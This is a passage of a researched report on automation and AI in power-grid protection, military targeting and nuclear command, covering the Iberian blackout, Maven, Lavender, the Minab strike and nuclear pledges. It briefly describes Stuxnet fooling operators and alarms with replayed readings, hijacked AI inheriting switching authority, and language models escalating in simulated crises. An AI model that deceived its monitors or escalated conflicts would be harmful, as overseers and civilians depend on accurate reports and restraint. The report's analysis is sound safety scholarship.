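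The last automatic defence cuts off customers when the frequency falls, because its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. It worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and cutting off customers can even raise the voltage. Another automatic system did better. It disconnected the lines to France at 12:33:21, and the rest of Europe kept its power.

Control room operators could not realistically intervene once the cascade began. They switched the shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage, and could not reconnect them in time. The panel recommends automatic switching, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists the lack of automation among the main reasons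 for the collapse.

Staff had made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. EPRI warns that so many actions can make it harder for operators to keep track of the state of the grid. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and have an interest in who is blamed, but the list of actions comes from the expert panel's earlier factual report.

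### Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid

Attackers can also sabotage automation, though they played no part in the accidents above. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, infected the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It drove centrifuges beyond their safe limits while replaying recordings of normal readings to both the control-room operators and the plant's automatic alarms.

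How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, but called their assessment preliminary. Langner (2017), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical analysis of the attack, argues that imitators would not need the resources of a state.

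In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later malicious software blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers could use the controls that the companies had built for their own staff, so they did not need to destroy any breakers. Similarly, anyone who took over an AI system with authority to switch lines would gain that authority. Ukrainian crews restored power by operating equipment manually, which a company can do only if it keeps enough people who know how.

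### Operators who did not know they were blind

At Three Mile Island, in Ohio and at Natanz, operators wrongly believed they could see the state of their plant or grid. The problem was milder in Spain. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), the transmission operator could not observe the substations where the overvoltage arose, which collect power from several plants. Rooftop solar panels, many of which also disconnected, were largely invisible to it too.

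American officers rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 because they could check them against separate sensors. Operators at Three Mile Island and FirstEnergy also had separate evidence, in the falling pressure and the phone calls, but they used the source they trusted to explain away this evidence, which was correct. A second source of information is useful only if people treat a disagreement between sources as a warning in itself. At Natanz, the attackers had corrupted the readings that both the staff and the alarms relied on.

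An AI assistant that condensed hundreds of alarms into a short summary would probably help operators on most days. But if it left out the one alarm that mattered, they would get no warning of the problem, much like FirstEnergy's operators when their alarm software failed. Before relying on such a tool, a utility would need a way to detect its silent failures, which FirstEnergy lacked even for a much simpler program.

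### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

A single relay is predictable, but the combined behavior of thousands of relays, inverters and power plants is much harder to predict, especially when different companies own them and choose the settings. Both blackouts came from combinations of device responses that nobody had predicted, even though every device followed a written rule.

Written rules made the failures easier to explain afterwards. The 2003 investigators simulated the cascade at 240 steps per second, and the simulation closely matched the recorded events until about 16:10:40, a few seconds into the full collapse. In Spain, however, the experts could not establish why some small wind and solar units, together worth 208 MW, had cut their output or disconnected. Learned controllers would make such reconstructions harder. If many plants used the same trained model, they might all make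 the same mistake at once, as the relays did in 2003.

Inquiries into blackouts and plant accidents, like those into the military shootdowns, examine failures and not routine successes, so they probably make automatic protection look worse than it is.

### Too fast for people

Operators at Three Mile Island had hours to correct their mistake. The 2003 cascade ended about seven minutes after the first harmful relay action, and the three large losses of generation in Spain took 21 seconds. At that speed, people can control what happens only in advance, by choosing settings, setting safety margins and deciding which trees to cut. Even these preparations can take too long. UKERC notes that Spain's grid operator had already identified the weakness in how renewable plants handled voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

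The investigations support automating the switching of shunt reactors, but also delaying the automatic disconnection of power plants so that they stay connected through a brief voltage spike. ENTSO-E describes the solutions as already technically feasible, and its main recommendations do not depend on AI.

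## How much do AI systems decide in targeting and weapons today?

In the strikes officials and journalists have described in detail, software finds and ranks targets and a person approves them. Weapons fire without a separate human decision mainly in air defence, as the Patriot does in auto-fire mode. Some attack drones steer themselves for the last few hundred metres, usually toward a target a pilot has picked.

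### A strike with Maven, step by step

The best-documented targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone video. Every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a type of operation) now has it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and NATO acquired a version in 2025. The table follows a strike on a missile launcher through six decision steps.

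| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and location data on one screen | Decide where to send drones and other sensors |
| Interpret | Draws a yellow box around the suspected launcher, and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones | Intelligence and imagery analysts confirm or reject the identification |
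| Propose | Ranks the launcher among other candidates and recommends an aircraft and a munition | Targeting staff check that the strike fits the operation's aims; lawyers review it |
| Choose | Presents the options and the supporting data | A commander approves or refuses |
| Act | Guides the missile to its coordinates | A crew launches it |
| Check | Helps to assess the damage | Analysts judge whether to strike again |

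Maven has changed the second and third steps most. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the American attack on Iran in February 2026, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, officials told Bloomberg for its investigation *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in the Los Angeles Times (2026). "Kill chain" is the military's name for the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.

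Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps reportedly needed about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. Whitworth also announced that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence in June, according to SoylentNews's repost of a Tom's Hardware article. If that has happened, software now handles the "interpret" step alone for some reports. Whitworth was speaking at Palantir's own conference, so his figures are best read as the system's peak performance.

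The Iran war gives a better idea of actual use. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That is an average of one target every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel and staff prepare some targets long in advance, so the average does not show how long each approval took. Whitworth's 1,000 recommendations an hour would be about 70 times the rate at which American forces struck targets. With candidate targets no longer scarce, the likely limits on the pace of strikes are weapons, aircraft and human review.

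A Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Only some of them choose targets. The Marine Corps uses Maven to file routine situation reports, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting.

### The American shift of 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces on 9 January to become "AI-first", in a memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers and users intend. The memo set a target of deploying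 the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible barriers.

One of the memo's seven lead projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Hegseth described its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon gave a narrower description when it launched the project on 25 June. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the first uses. A defence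 intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were building agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official said that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

The joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to fire at, changed between the memo and the launch. The version approved in April has a new chapter on the future, which includes the passage about systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The same chapter goes further in a sentence quoted by NDTV, which says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and reminds commanders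 that they remain responsible for complying with the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The Air Force has since revised its own targeting doctrine to include updates from the joint text, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The June press release made the same claim about Agent Network alone. The official's statement and the doctrine's chapter can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. The statement fits Maven as officials describe it, since a person approves each target. It is harder to reconcile with the Patriot's auto-fire mode, unless "AI" excludes automation that follows written rules. The official also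 said that commanders stay "in charge of every decision", which would mean deciding whether to interrupt the action in a system where AI starts it.

### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to spread drones and robotic systems through all the armed services. According to Military Times, he argued that war is changing faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment and pointed to Ukraine as the model for rapid adaptation. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command.

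The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, although the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no such law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar robotics command into its version of the annual defence bill, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). By early December, however, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the final bill looked tenuous and that the chairman of the House committee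 had signalled problems. The start-up money depends on a separate budget bill, whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

Creating the command would mainly affect how many autonomous systems the United States owns and how strongly someone lobbies for them. It would not in itself hand any decision to a machine. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* that the Senate's version would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems".

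### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed figures about AI targeting come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in 2023. Officers had checked a sample of its results and found the system about 90% accurate. Some of those interviewed said they then spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

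If the 90% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were marked wrongly. Nobody outside the army can say how many of them Israel attacked. The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ partly in wording, since a system that scores each person can be both a database and a tool for identifying militants. They also differ on whether analysts did examine each target independently, which only the army's own records could settle.

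The second system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said a targeting system had raised output from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The army has acknowledged Gospel more openly than Lavender and says an analyst must reach the same conclusion as the software before a target goes forward.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

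Radio jamming in Ukraine has led developers to build autonomy into the weapon itself. A pilot flies a small attack drone by video, then chooses a vehicle and marks it. Software follows the marked shape in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported a success rate of 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation, compared with 10 to 20% for drones flown manually throughout.

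The pilot still chooses the target, and the machine takes over only the "act" step. The Pentagon's definitions class this as a semi-autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance or the software switches to a similar shape beside it. The strike comes a few seconds after the pilot's decision, and that delay grows the longer the weapon guides itself.

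Russia is moving the same way. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a captured Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Ukraine has reason to emphasize Russian capabilities, and a captured drone is better evidence of what it can compute than of how its crew used it. According to a CSIS estimate cited by SoylentNews, Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, and the data go into AI platforms.

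### China and Britain

Less is public about China. Chinese strategists have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, and in 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 2,800 Chinese military contract notices related to AI. Such notices show what the Chinese armed forces want to buy but are poor evidence of how much a Chinese commander lets software decide.

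Britain is building a "digital targeting web", promised for 2027 in the government's 2025 defence review, to connect sensors and weapons across its forces. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Australian Army's journal The Cove compares this with the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, and neither phrase defines "appropriate".

### The strike on the school in Minab

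On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg.

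The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still classified the site as military. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. No lawyer, analyst or commander along the chain caught the mistake.

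The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. They could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed the White House's demand for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets, and deep cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

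None of this establishes that an AI system chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes that point and notes that the head of Central Command says humans keep the final authority over what to attack. Global Security Review argued before the September reporting that flawed intelligence was the more likely cause. Investigators for the United Nations found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that finding applies whatever tools the staff used. AI's role was still unresolved in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

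The original error was human and predated Maven's role in the war. The United States made a similar error in 1999, when it mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for its intended target and bombed it, using databases that lacked the embassy's current address. At Minab, AI may have added speed and false reassurance. When a target list takes hours to compile, someone has time to check a photograph, though a slower process did not prevent the error in 1999. The reported evidence, which comes from people who have seen the file, suggests that misplaced trust in Maven was a contributing cause, but it cannot show whether the strike would have happened without the software.

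### Why armed forces delegate

Speed matters most in missile defence, where hundreds of drones and missiles can arrive within a few hours, as an analyst points out in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. Delegating decisions to machines here saves lives on the defending side, and most incoming missiles have no one on board.

Jamming is another reason to make drones autonomous, because a drone that needs a pilot is useless without a link. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, reports that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told his forces to assume that they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" and jammed across the spectrum. Both sides in Ukraine also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control to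 the end, but the drone has less range and agility.

Militaries also use AI because they collect more data than their analysts can read. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Software that reads this leftover data doesn't take decisions away from people, at least until staff start to treat its summary as complete.

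These reasons do not cover every use. The need for speed is a strong argument for using AI to intercept a missile, but a weak one for using it to verify an address. The building in Minab had stood there for years. Planners wanted to strike many sites at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but staff could have checked a fixed site long before the war.

### How two cautious rivals can both automate

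The remaining reason is fear of a faster rival. This fear can lead two countries to a result neither wants, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to keep people in control of their weapons ("restrain") or hand control to machines ("automate"). In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

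| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to mutual automation, worth 2. But if B restrains, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by restraining. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by restraining. Automating is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both automate and get 2 each.

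Three changes to the game would overturn this result. The simplest is for automation to do enough harm to the country that adopts it, through friendly fire, accidents or a war it did not intend. If that harm exceeds one point, the country does better to hold back whatever its rival does, and would do so without a treaty.

A penalty for automating against a restrained rival would also help. If sanctions or retaliation reduce the offender's payoff from 4 to 2, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. Automation is still the best reply to automation, though, so restraint depends on trust. With these numbers, a country does better by restraining only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to restrain.

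The third change is to repeat the game. Suppose each country holds back from automating until the other automates, and then automates permanently. A country that automates first gains one point now but loses one in every later round. Both will therefore hold back if they value a point in the next round at least half as much as a point in this one.

Penalties and repetition both require each side to see what the other has done, which is the hard part. A country can use satellite images to count another's missile silos, but not to tell how much a drone's software decides.

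In terms of this table, Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment means that automation harms a country less than falling behind does. He may be right, but the memo doesn't estimate either harm, and a 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time to measure the harm from automation. Countries can also automate some tasks and not others. A country that automates missile defence and data analysis gets much of the benefit of speed while people still choose what to attack. Iran did not have faster AI, and the pace in February came from the American plan.

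### Would automation reduce civilian harm?

Some targeting experts think more AI is the answer to errors like Minab. In the article that NDTV carried, several of them suggested automatically checking each target against public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues from case studies that the US military can adopt AI responsibly and improve how it plans strikes. Machines do not tire, and stress does not distort their reading of data, as it seems to have done aboard the USS Vincennes. More accurate drones should also need fewer attempts to hit a tank, and so cause fewer stray explosions.

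Minab supports the first part of this argument. Commercial satellite images and an analyst's notes contained evidence that the site was a school, and a program that compared them with the targeting database could have flagged the discrepancy. After the strike, Palantir built such tools into Maven, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. If the tools work, their absence in February reflected a choice to build other things first.

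Whether the time AI saves helps protect civilians depends on how commanders use it. Staff who prepare a target list in minutes could spend the hours saved checking it. The Pentagon had cut the staff of several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90% when it struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that an exclusive focus on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians, however good the tools are.

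More strikes can also mean more mistakes, even if each strike is more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older process manages 50 strikes a day and hits the wrong place once in 100 strikes, or once every two days. If AI halves the error rate but raises the pace to 340 strikes a day, the average in Iran, the number of wrong strikes rises to more than three every two days. A defender of AI could reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner, so the fair comparison is the harm done to achieve the same military result.

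Nobody can yet compare the rate of wrong strikes with and without Maven, because the Pentagon has not published the number of wrong strikes among the 13,000 in Iran or a figure for a similar campaign without it.

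## Where could AI enter decisions about nuclear weapons?

AI could influence a nuclear decision long before anyone gives a launch order. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. American officers repeat that promise whenever they discuss AI, but they also want software to sort warning data, prepare the president's options and route the orders.

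Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired air force general who ran Project Maven in its early years, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications. But the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, states that early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice* that American satellites have recognised the heat of missile launches automatically since the 1970s. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of newer AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence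 analysis and office work.

### From detection to launch

An intercontinental missile may give only 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and a missile fired from a submarine or a neighbouring country only a few. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor, and radars track the missile once it rises above their horizon. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that learns to tell missiles from other objects by speed, shape and altitude. The aim is to show operators fewer false tracks. Software could also detect when a sensor's readings look faulty. But a system trained on past launches may misidentify a new type of missile or a decoy built to fool it, and it can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening.

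Staff then have to judge whether the objects on their screens are an attack. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, suggests adding intelligence on how ready the other side's nuclear forces are. This information is relevant, but using it well means judging another government's intentions, and software has little data to learn this from. Missile tests supply plenty of data on launches, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute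 SIPRI, points out that there have been very few nuclear crises.

The American president has a binder of reference material, called the Black Book, to help with a decision under time pressure. Long describes how software could gradually replace it. A tablet could first show the same pages, then link them to databases, then offer information that the president seems to be looking for, and finally recommend a course of action. No step looks drastic, but each gives the software more influence over what the president considers.

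General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in 2024 he would like to bring a president options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him, along with his promise that AI will never make the decision. In two minutes, a president would hardly notice an option the software had left out. The advice may also be poor, since language models have escalated in several simulated crises.

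If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon sends a short encrypted message to the forces by several routes at once. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signals an enemy had compromised. Hays rates automatic rerouting a medium risk, since it could accidentally cut out key decision-makers. Neuman himself warned that if someone had corrupted the data, nobody could tell whether the output was right.

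At the launch sites, crews check the order's codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the correct code. These steps are meant to slow the process down, and Hays worries that software built for speed would work against them. Long considers a more ambitious use, in which software finds a replacement if a missile fails at launch. He places this among the riskier uses, even if the president has authorised the software to do it. None of the officers TWZ quotes asks for AI that can release a weapon.

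### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Before treating a warning as real, American officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology. Sunlight reflected off high clouds can fool an infrared sensor, as it probably did in Petrov's case, but it doesn't affect radar.

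An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Each sensor almost always detects a real attack, and each raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm, given an attack) ÷ P(alarm)

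In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack and 1,000 false alarms from the satellites, so about one satellite alarm in 1,000 would be real. The radar would also raise a false alarm on one of those 1,000 days. When both sensors raise an alarm, there is therefore an even chance that the attack is real.

Now suppose one AI system processes the data from both sensors, and its mistakes raise the chance of a joint false alarm to one in 10,000 per day. The table adds two cases in which AI also makes each sensor more accurate.

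| Alarm | Real attacks in a million days | False alarms in a million days | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, before the other reports | 1 | 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| Both sensors, independent | 1 | 1 | About 50% |
| Both sensors, shared AI | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| Both sensors, separate AI that cuts each one's false alarms to a tenth | 1 | 0.01 | About 99% |
| Both sensors, shared AI that does the same, but one false alarm in ten affects both | 1 | 10 | About 9% |

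With the shared system in the third row, a false double alarm would occur about once every 27 years instead of once every 2,700. This increase requires only that when one sensor raises a false alarm, the other does too one time in ten. Two separate programs could have the same problem if developers trained them on the same flawed simulations.

AI may well make each warning sensor more accurate. The last two rows show that the gain is very large if the two systems stay separate, but if they share a weakness, a double alarm can become less trustworthy than it was with the older, less accurate sensors.

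Real false-alarm rates are secret, and the chance of an attack varies. In a crisis it might be one in 1,000 per day. A double alarm from the shared system in the third row would then be false about one time in 11, but officers who believed the sensors were independent would expect only one in 1,000 such alarms to be false.

The rule also works in reverse, so if satellites report missiles but a working radar that should detect them doesn't, the attack is almost certainly not real. Officers could not have made this check in 1979 and 1980 if a single program had produced both displays.

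Software cannot speed up the radar's confirmation much, because the missile first has to rise into view. A military that wants to save more minutes will therefore be tempted to act on the satellites alone. Hays warns that automation built for speed could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report.

### What the nuclear states have pledged

The narrower pledges require human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the broader ones also cover the steps that inform it, such as warning and advice. The Arms Control Association has collected the texts, including the national reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

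| Statement | What people are to control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where they are "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions | No |
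| China, white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 NPT report | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, 2026 NPT report | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

Suppose software classifies a radar signal as a missile and drafts a briefing that recommends one response. The president reads the briefing and approves the response. This would satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, because a person made the decision. It would also satisfy the quoted clause of section 1638 if people then carried out the order. Under the 2022 wording, a person would also have to control the classification and the briefing, if these count as "critical".

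No state has said which actions are critical, a central gap that Su and colleagues identify and that is hard to fill. The words could mean that an analyst must check each reported launch against the original data, or only that an officer must be present when the software reports one. They cannot sensibly mean that a person must process every infrared reading, since computers have done that for decades.

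In its May 2026 NPT report, the United States promises a human in the loop "in all cases", but leaves out the older text's phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and it may be only that. Read literally, though, the new text could require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, while the older text required human control of every critical action.

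France's report for the conference refers to the 2022 commitment. Pakistan has also endorsed the broad wording, in a document from a 2024 summit on military AI. The Arms Control Association's list does not include Israel or North Korea.

The nuclear states have been much less willing to accept a text written by others. In late 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, the United Nations reported. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December, and *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. The votes against it suggest that these governments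 want to define human control for themselves, but they don't show that any of them plans to let machines decide.

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. They told Su and colleagues privately that promising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States dropped the principle from a 2023 declaration on military AI because of these doubts, as it wanted other states to support the declaration.

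### Should AI have any part in warning and advice?

Some would keep AI out of nuclear command entirely. Deen (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, attributes to the United Nations the view that putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is an "unacceptable risk", although the General Assembly's resolution asks for human control, not a ban. The case for a ban is that nobody can test such a system in a real nuclear crisis, and a single serious error could kill millions. The main difficulty is that missile warning has used automation from the start, so a ban would need to distinguish the software officers already rely on from the software it forbids. Keeping the present system also has risks, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show.

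Long makes the clearest case for the opposite view, arguing that the risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing, semi-automated system. He gives no error rates for either, so this is an expert's judgement. Hays argues that if AI clarified warnings sooner, more people could confer for longer before the president had to decide.

That benefit depends on whether governments give the minutes they save to the president or plan for a faster response instead. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 argued that delay can itself calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. A president can also gain time without AI by waiting until after the first explosions to decide, since missile submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate. Much of the time pressure comes from the United States keeping the option to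 launch its land-based missiles before enemy warheads can destroy them.

In some cases faster analysis would not help much. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. But a BrahMos with a nuclear warhead would look much the same on radar as one without, so faster analysis would still not reliably distinguish them.

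Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and make missile tracking more consistent, but he thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in launching, probably outweigh the benefits. He is more concerned about systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. For example, a language model might summarise intelligence reports for a regional headquarters, whose assessment then goes into a briefing for the president. Both the president and the briefer may be unaware that AI shaped it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

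The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* shares the concern that human-in-the-loop pledges miss the main danger. It focuses on software that predicts launches, which could tempt a government to strike first. Dual phenomenology could not check such a prediction, because there would be no missile yet for radar to confirm. AI that finds submarines or mobile launchers could have a similar effect. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to use them early, even if people make every decision on both sides.

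The pledges also rely on leaders wanting humans to make the decision. Long points out that a dictator without a trusted successor might not. The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly because its leaders did not trust their officers enough to give them the authority to launch. A future ruler might see an AI imitation of himself as his most loyal deputy.

### Turning the pledges into rules

As of July 2026, the major nuclear states were not holding talks on how to put human control into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. The Federation of American Scientists and SIPRI have both proposed ways to start.

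The Federation of American Scientists would start with uses such as maintenance and finding software flaws, where a failure does less damage. In a 2026 report, it calls for "firebreaks" so that a tool approved for one of these jobs could not be moved into warning or advice without new tests and fresh authorisation. The Pentagon's Project Maven grew from video analysis into targeting, which shows that this kind of expansion is a realistic danger. In a 2025 memo, the Federation also recommends testing the software and its operators together, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure.

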